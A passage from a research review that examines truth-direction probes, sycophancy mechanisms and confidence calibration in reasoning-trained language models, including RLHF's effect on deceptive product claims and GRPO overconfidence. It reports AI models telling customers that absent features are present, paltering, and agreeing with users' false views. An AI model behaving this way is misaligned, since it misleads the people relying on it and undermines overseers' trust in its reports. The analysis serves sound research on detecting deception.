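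However, such a direction can easily arise from unrelated features. Suppose that true and false facts differ by 4 units along one axis and not at all along a second, that honest and sycophantic answers differ by 4 units along the second axis only, and that the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe for either axis scores 0.998 on its own examples and 0.5 on the others. A probe that adds the two axes together scores 0.98 on both. It would look like a general truth direction, although the model in this example has no feature that represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility in their discussion.

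To find narrow directions, they also trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until they had removed the general directions. Probes trained on what remained still worked on their own kind of statement but performed near chance on most others. So the activations contain information specific to particular kinds of truth, however one interprets the general direction.

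A steering experiment in Llama 3.1 8B tested whether the model uses these directions. For 1,024 factual questions, the researchers compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with the narrow directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% with the narrow directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one.

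Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may suit monitoring but not control. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the effects are small and the test favored most of the narrow directions. Those came from factual statements and the questions were factual, whereas the general direction also drew on sycophancy examples. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, though there is little reason to expect it to help on questions where no user has given an opinion.

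### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

The ordinary cosine similarity between probes was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Cosine similarity treats all 8,192 dimensions of the activations equally, but nearly all the variation in these data lies in fewer than about a hundred. A probe can have large weights on dimensions that hardly vary, and these weights can dominate the cosine while barely affecting the probe's scores.

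The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. If two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 1 and 0.0001, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 100) / 101, or −0.98, so they seem to point in opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or +0.98, because the second dimension varies too little to matter, and the two probes would rank statements almost identically.

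Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis fit explained at least 95% of the variance and the cosine fit as little as 1%.

The measure predicts transfer so well because its formula is exactly the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. The probe trained on the test domain separates true from false there almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must separate them too. This makes the measure a much better guide than the angles discussed earlier, but it mostly restates the transfer result in geometric terms. Calculating it also requires activations from the new domain and a probe already trained there, so it can't predict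 failure on a kind of deception that nobody has labelled yet.

### Base and chat models compared

Ying and colleagues refitted their probes on base models to find out whether post-training causes the failure. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The same pattern appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and in transfer from sycophancy to facts. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood.

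The finding is less robust outside the Llama family. In Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the difference appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights (1 instead of 0.0001). There may be a good reason to prefer the stronger penalty, since it discourages a probe from relying on dimensions that vary little. The sycophancy examples are answers that the tested model changed, so the base and chat versions were probably tested on different questions. The comparison also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, because it includes only the base and chat versions.

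The sycophancy results do not contradict the successful transfer of truth probes on plain facts, because they concern where a different set of answers falls along the truth direction.

In the sycophancy pairs, the user endorses both answers, so a direction that represented assertability, or what the user would accept, should score them about equally, while a direction that represented truth should separate them. The chat models' fact probes, at around 0.6, are closer to the first case, and the base models' probes, at 0.74, are about midway between the two. This is the expected pattern if preference tuning makes a model rely on assertability, though the concerns about format and difficulty apply here too.

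### When claims drift from what the model has read

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same conflict in what models tell customers. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In the main experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant and can see a table of product features. The customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices.

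The researchers varied whether the table listed that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest of three products, giving 3,600 scenarios. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The "before" models were already tuned as assistants, judging by published replies that open with phrases such as "I'd be happy to help you with that", so neither model in each comparison is a base model. A second language model sorted the replies by the claims in them. The table below gives the results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of replies.

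| What the model had read | Claimed present: before | After | Claimed uncertain: before | After | Claimed absent: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

In one scenario, a customer insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the model named the two products that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a third product, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", although the product table did not give its filter type.

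Cramér's V summarises such a table in one number, from 0 if the claims are unrelated to what the model had read to 1 if one completely determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after tuning. The tuned model's claims still depended partly on what it had read, because it said a feature was absent about 26% of the time when it was absent and about 1% of the time when it was present. But a customer could rely on its assurances far less. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. When a feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present 71% of the time after RLHF, up from 19%.

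The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the reward. Liang and colleagues trained the model for user satisfaction, and more than 80% of the tuned model's replies earned the top rating. On a separate benchmark with a hundred assistant roles, the same model's use of empty or misleading language rose by only about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task.

### Does the belief measure capture belief?

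Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF left the model's beliefs about the products largely intact and weakened its commitment to reporting them. To estimate a belief, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered only "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and recorded the probability of the first token. Their "Bullshit Index" then compares beliefs with claims:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the belief, a probability, and the claim, coded 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims that the first two are true and the last two false. The correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it then claims that the third is true as well, with its beliefs unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. After RLHF, the measured index rose by 0.285. The increase in claims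 was greatest for statements to which the model gave a low probability.

This is suggestive, but a correlation between beliefs and claims can fall because the claims changed, the beliefs changed, or both, and the index can't distinguish these cases. To show that the beliefs stayed the same, a study would need to count how often the yes-or-no answers matched the product table before and after tuning.

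The two questions also offered different choices. The judge could mark a claim as uncertain, while the belief question forced the model to pick yes or no even when the table left the feature unspecified. Neither answer is right in those cases, and a model that was properly unsure might split its probability between the two or favour "no" as the cautious answer. Deception rose most in these cases, where the belief measure is weakest.

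A more basic problem is that the "internal belief" is another output. RLHF can alter the probabilities that a model assigns to answer options, as the calibration studies found, and it might have made the model agreeable in conversation while hardly affecting its answers to terse numbered questions. Such a difference between two ways of asking would still be interesting, but nobody looked at the activations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture the model's uncertainty. The facts were also in the prompt, so the test shows at most that the tuned model can still read a feature from a table, and it gives little evidence of what the model has learned about the world.

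The index can also be high because a model's beliefs barely vary, since such beliefs can't correlate much with anything. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on their broader benchmark, but for that benchmark they used only scenarios containing an unfavourable fact, which the prompt stated outright. A competent model should give nearly every statement in those scenarios a high probability, so a value near 1 need not mean indifference to truth.

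Even a perfect truth probe would miss some of what changed in the shopping task, because RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. For example, "Option B is the cheapest option that may meet your requirement" is arguably true, so a probe that flags false sentences would not flag it.

### Competing explanations

On one reading, post-training changed how the model represents truth, so that an answer the user has endorsed no longer looks false along the direction that separates true from false facts. Ying and colleagues favour this reading and suggest it may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

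But post-training can make a model much less sycophantic without much change in how it represents truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with newer post-training. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the attention heads involved in both sycophancy and judging facts stayed largely the same. (An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one.) Pandey also used DPO to train Mistral 7B against sycophancy, which cut the rate from 28% to 2%, and a probe still transferred between sycophancy and false statements about as well as before.

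A second reading is that post-training strengthened the chat model's separate representation of the user's view and left its representation of truth much as before. The most direct evidence comes from a follow-up by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They took questions that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when asked alone but wrongly after a user stated a wrong answer. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from the run without the user's answer into the run with it, to see which heads restored the right answer.

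A small set of heads in the early and middle layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Copying four of them reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Later heads, from layer 17 on, retrieved the answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model, the later heads had almost the same effect as in the chat model, about 0.12 on a scale where 1 means full restoration. The ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the chat model. Post-training therefore appears to have more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads and left retrieval almost unchanged. However, the base model was given the opinion without a chat template, as a bare "The answer is (B)", so the template may account for some of the increase.

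The results in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) can also support this reading, although the paper interprets them differently. In the chat model Qwen3 30B, the researchers computed one direction for agreeing with a user's false claim and another for agreeing with a true one. The cosine similarity between the two fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, and steering with one direction hardly affected the other kind of agreement. They conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement are distinct.

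Two ordinary features would produce the same pattern. Let A be the direction for agreeing with the user and T the direction for stating a truth, perpendicular to each other. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to A − T and the direction for genuine agreement to A + T. Their cosine is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

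This is 1 when the truth feature is absent and 0 when the two features are equally strong. The measured values would then mean that the agreement feature is present from the early layers and the truth feature becomes equally strong by layer 25. The steering results also fit this interpretation. When the user's claim is false, adding A and subtracting T both push the model towards agreement. When the claim is true, adding A still pushes towards agreement, but subtracting T pushes away from it.

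If that is right, the chat model represents truth even in a reply that sides with the user. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in these datasets, so the researchers probably supplied most of the sycophantic replies themselves. A model may well register an error in a reply that someone else wrote for it, but not when it has switched to the same answer under pressure. That would reconcile this result with the near-chance scores that Ying and colleagues obtained on answers the model had changed itself.

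A similar difference explains why Pandey found that probes trained on sycophancy detect false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. Those probes compared prompts in which the user stated a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user stated a correct one, at the last token before the model replied, which is close to an ordinary test of whether a statement is false. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, which Pandey takes as evidence that the model registers the error and agrees anyway. The result shows that the heads help the model disagree with false opinions, but their signal may be weak or absent in the cases where the model agrees.

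A separate representation of the user's view explains only part of what Ying and colleagues found. If post-training strengthens a signal that the user's answer conflicts with the model's own, a probe trained on sycophantic answers will rely on that signal and transfer worse to facts. But fact probes would get worse at detecting sycophantic answers only if the user's opinion also weakened or drowned out the truth signal. Chen and colleagues describe how this could happen. In their account, the opinion arrives before retrieval starts and later heads then fetch the user's answer, so the right answer may never come up.

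When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found a largely different set of heads at work, several of which encoded the original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of backing down in two small chat models and found only limited overlap between the direction for it and directions for truthfulness. In these cases the model appears to have the right answer available when it gives that answer up.

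Another possibility is that the model changed its answer for a reason. An expert's opinion is evidence. If the chat model gives it more weight than the base model does, the new answer becomes the one it treats as correct, and a truth probe should score it as true. The low AUROC would then reflect a problem with the label "lie" rather than a failure of the probe. This fits the finding that Llama 3.3 70B gave way mostly when it was unsure, but it fits less well with the shopping assistants, which had the facts and received no evidence from the customer, only a wish.

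Some fairly small experiments could narrow this down. Researchers could place the same wrong answer in the assistant's reply after no user opinion, after a wrong opinion from an expert, and after the same opinion from someone who admits to guessing. If a fact probe flags the answer only when there is no opinion, the format of the questions isn't the cause. If it flags the answer after the guess but not after the expert's opinion, the model is probably treating the opinion as evidence. Applying the base model's frozen probe to the chat model's changed answers would show whether the answers themselves moved along the old direction or only the refitted probe changed.

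## Confidence in reasoning-trained models

Raters' preference for confident answers may contribute to overconfidence in preference-tuned models. Reasoning training uses no raters, so this source of overconfidence should disappear. Three studies published between May and July 2025 measured the stated confidence of reasoning models, and their main findings appear to conflict.

### Three studies from 2025

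Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the most optimistic conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, all built on models with about 32 billion parameters, with counterparts tuned for ordinary chat. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct; GLM-Z1 with GLM-4; and EXAONE Deep with EXAONE 3.5. Qwen3 can answer with or without visible reasoning, so they compared its two modes.

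Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The model worked out an answer, reasoned about how sure it was, and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

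Yoon and colleagues scored the results by ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it. The reasoning model did better on all three measures in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and its counterpart had a higher AUROC in the other three. The table shows results on the two factual sets for four of the reasoning models.

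| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
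| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (chat) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Higher accuracy does not explain the gains. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, but it was better calibrated and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The table leaves out QwQ and the reasoning mode of Qwen3 because the paper prints identical figures for both on every set. This is presumably a copying error, and it makes at least six of the 36 comparisons unreliable.

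This seems to conflict with Damani et al.'s conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for reasoning training. GRPO draws several responses to each question, and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and another on mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

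They compared the usual right-or-wrong reward (RLVR) with a reward for calibrated confidence, which they call RLCR. In the table, "Other subjects" is the average over question sets unlike the training data.

| Trained on | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
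| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLVR lowered ECE on the subject of training and raised it only on other subjects, so the claim that it hurts calibration needs qualifying. The improvement means little, though, because the HotpotQA model's ECE of 0.37 is exactly what a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer and being right 63% of the time. On the other subjects, the measured ECE of 0.46 also matches what constant 100% confidence would give. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it carried no information about which answers were right, and the base model's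 carried very little.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU, but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA. All four tended to be overconfident, and often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

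### What the studies compared

Yoon and colleagues claimed that reasoning models are better calibrated than their chat counterparts, and Mei and colleagues claimed that reasoning models are overconfident. Both can be true. Qwen2.5-Instruct was easy to improve on, since it gave a confidence of 85% or 95% on more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range but rarely went below 55%, so it was overconfident on NonambigQA, where half its answers were wrong. Mei and colleagues did not test non-reasoning models for comparison, so their results don't show whether reasoning training made calibration worse.

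Difficulty accounts for much of the pattern across question sets, because an overconfident model's ECE falls as its accuracy rises. Mei and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five sets was −1 for Gemini and nearly −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. For Claude it was −0.69, which suggests that its stated confidence responded more to difficulty, though five data points per model are very few.

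AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether training changed how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The results still conflict on this measure. The reasoning models in the first table score 0.01 to 0.10 higher than their chat counterparts, whereas RLVR lowered a base model's AUROC from slightly above chance to chance or below.

Part of the explanation may be that the two groups of "reasoning models" learned to reason differently. R1-Distill-Qwen, a distilled reasoning model, already had most of the gain over Qwen2.5-Instruct. Skywork made OR1-Preview by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model of this kind, and the further changes were small and mixed. ECE rose by 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.02 on NonambigQA, while AUROC rose by about 0.01 on both. The models of Damani et al. had no long reasoning examples to imitate. Their RLVR model averaged 92 tokens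 per response on HotpotQA, which leaves little room to consider an alternative and switch to it.

The results also depend on how confidence is measured. Damani et al. also took the average probability of the tokens in the RLVR model's answer. On HotpotQA this had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.50 for the confidence the same model stated about the same answers. The token probabilities were therefore better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but they were just as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36. None of the three studies measured agreement among sampled answers, so the base model's very poor stated confidence here is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran et al. that base models are calibrated on that measure.

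### Credit to training or to reasoning at answer time

Yoon and colleagues argue that the gains come from "slow thinking", in which the model explores alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. To test this, they cut off each model's reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily with more reasoning, while the chat models showed no consistent trend. On NonambigQA, the chat models had their best Brier scores before they wrote any reasoning.

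They also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and asked for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.042 with the original text and 0.063 without the part in which it assessed its own confidence. When GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the ECE was 0.109. When it removed the alternatives and the backtracking, the ECE was 0.161, no better than the 0.150 without any reasoning. The last edit is not an entirely fair test, because it deletes every consideration against the answer. But it shows that stated confidence depends on the text the model has just written.

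The edit that removed the hedging phrases made ECE worse but raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. After the edit, the model stated almost no confidence levels other than 95% and 65%, and most of its answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong.

In the most informative test, which involved no training, Yoon and colleagues added three examples of slow thinking from R1-Distill-Qwen to the chat models' prompts. The examples came from TriviaQA questions that were not used in the test.

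| Chat model | TriviaQA ECE: before | After | TriviaQA AUROC: before | After | NonambigQA ECE: before | After | NonambigQA AUROC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.658 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.631 | 0.796 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.573 | 0.715 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.712 | 0.798 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.670 | 0.759 |

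Every figure improved, while accuracy changed by at most three points. The "before" figures are somewhat worse than those of the same models in the main experiment, which exaggerates the gains. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-Instruct on NonambigQA ended up below its main-experiment score of 0.720. Even so, GLM-4 with three examples did about as well as GLM-Z1 on TriviaQA and had a much lower ECE on NonambigQA.

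This suggests that the chat models could already assess their answers fairly well if they wrote the right sort of text first. Training may simply make them write it by default. If so, the better calibration isn't evidence that the training reward gave the model a new representation of truth. The test covers only factual questions and chat models, so it doesn't establish that a base model could do the same. The examples might also have taught the models to give lower confidence scores, which would reduce ECE in an overconfident model but would not by itself raise AUROC.

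Asking a model to comment on its confidence is less effective than having it reconsider the question. When Damani et al. told their RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other subjects. Removing the confidence assessment from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning also had little effect. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of the number matters too, because a model that states its confidence before reasoning can't base it on that reasoning.

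More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, and found no consistent gain. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more. If a model never learned an obscure fact, extra reasoning can't provide it, but can generate more text supporting a guess.

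They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. With accuracy fixed at zero, the ECE is the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Asking a fresh copy of the model to find flaws in the reasoning made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated but Claude worse calibrated.

### What unmodified GRPO does

Several studies in 2026 followed confidence during reasoning training itself, which avoids the problem of comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

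Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with unmodified GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult competition exam. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which includes only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model had become more accurate.

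*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three sizes of Qwen3. It measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". On CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered its ECE from 0.30 to 0.24. Average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, barely changed (about 0.97 before training and 0.98 after), so the lower ECE came entirely from higher accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by only one percentage point but cut ECE to 0.07.

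The theory of proper losses predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison is confounded because the fine-tuned models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz et al. find that a model's reasoning usually settles on an answer before the final token, which then copies it with a probability near 1. Answer-token probability is a poor measure of confidence for any model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It worked somewhat better for Damani et al., because their HotpotQA answers were short free texts that could still vary in wording.

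*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to an independent replication of the RLVR results. Lee and Lee trained three models with GRPO on the same collection of mathematics problems that Damani et al. used, and measured the models' stated confidence.

| Starting model | Questions | Accuracy: before | After | ECE: before | After | AUROC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41.2% | 56.9% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
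| Qwen2.5-7B | Other subjects | 43.5% | 47.6% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 55.6% | 66.6% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 51.4% | 47.2% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | Mathematics | 33.2% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | Other subjects | 46.0% | 40.5% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

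The earlier pattern holds in all three models. ECE falls on mathematics, where accuracy rises, and increases elsewhere, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC falls in five of the six rows. The Llama results are also evidence against a simple rule that distilled models keep reliable confidence under further reinforcement learning, as OR1-Preview seemed to. The Llama model was badly overconfident on mathematics even before GRPO. However, its starting accuracy of 33% is surprisingly low for a distilled reasoning model and may be partly due to the prompt or a limit on response length.

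### Why a right-or-wrong reward fails to protect confidence

Ma and colleagues use a version of the earlier argument about expected reward to conclude that overconfidence follows from the objective itself. This is too strong as stated, because any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, and a model that is always right and always certain is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence arises when the sharpened probabilities carry over to similar questions that the model gets wrong, as Ma and colleagues also point out.

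Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied a narrower kind of confidence. They tested whether right responses had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong responses to the same question. In Qwen2.5-Math models, log-probability became steadily worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones during GRPO training, while accuracy improved.

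The GRPO update provably increases the average gap between right and wrong responses, but a larger average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose the right response scores 1.0 higher than the wrong one in one pair and 0.1 lower in another. The average gap is 0.45, and one of the two pairs is in the right order. If training changes the gaps to 2.0 and −0.2, the average doubles to 0.9, but still only one pair is in the right order. GRPO can keep widening the gaps that are already positive without ever correcting the pairs where the model favours the wrong response.

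Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to give probabilities for uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, whereas two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, gave well-calibrated ones. The overconfidence arose because GRPO divides each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation, and removing that step restored calibration.

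Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, that the penalty is the squared error, and that the model's predictions cluster around 0.7. When the event happens, slightly higher predictions get more reward, at a rate proportional to 0.3. When it doesn't, slightly lower ones get more, at a rate proportional to 0.7. On average, the upward push (0.7 × 0.3) and the downward push (0.3 × 0.7) balance, so the predictions stay where they are. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong, and because the event happens 70% of the time, the predictions then drift towards 1.

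This step can't fully explain the results on mathematics, because Wang and colleagues had already removed it and the ranking still got worse.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

RLCR requires the model to state a confidence q with its answer, and pays

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward for different stated confidences.

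| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

A reward based only on whether the answer is correct does not depend on the confidence the model states, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) also scores the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.6.

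The reward also keeps the incentive to answer correctly. When a model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the best choice is always the answer most likely to be right. If the reward only penalized miscalibration, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani et al. prove that some proper scoring rules do not preserve the incentive either. If the penalty were the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, an honest answer at 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

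In experiments by Damani et al., RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy as RLVR, with a much lower ECE and a higher AUROC. Most of the improvement in calibration came from training. When Damani et al. told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's 0.37. Calibration was considerably worse on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.21.

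The model learns to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. On HotpotQA, the checker accepted only answers that matched the key's exact wording, so a well-calibrated confidence also had to account for the chance that a correct answer was worded differently. Two-thirds of the questions lacked a needed paragraph, so the model could earn much of the reward by noticing when a paragraph was missing.

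RLCR may also reduce accuracy more than the original experiments suggest. Lee and Lee found that it lowered ECE in all three models, but its accuracy on mathematics was 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 points below RLVR's. Ma and colleagues also found a loss of accuracy, which they attribute to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They argue that when an overconfident model is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, making the right responses more likely also raises its average confidence.

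Their own fix, DCPO, gives the reasoning tokens only the correctness reward and the tokens that state the confidence only a calibration reward. The confidence target also depends on the whole group of sampled responses, so if six out of eight are right, the model learns to state a confidence nearer 0.75 than 0 or 1. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy matched that of unmodified GRPO, and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model. However, a group target teaches the model how hard a question is and doesn't help it distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

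Wang and colleagues address that second ability with a method that gives the largest updates to pairs in which the wrong response has the higher probability. On AIME 2025, it raised the AUROC within questions from 0.54 under GRPO to 0.79 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.63 to 0.78 in the smaller one, with similar or better accuracy. This helps a user choose among several responses, but it doesn't calibrate the probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues adjust the probability of the answer token directly and report ECE reductions of up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

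RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, adds penalties based on the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. It had the lowest ECE in most of their comparisons. But with these penalties, the expected reward is no longer highest when the model states its confidence accurately. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the best confidence to state in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would be about 0.48. The method may work partly because it lowers the confidence of overconfident models, which would make it risky for a model that was already calibrated.

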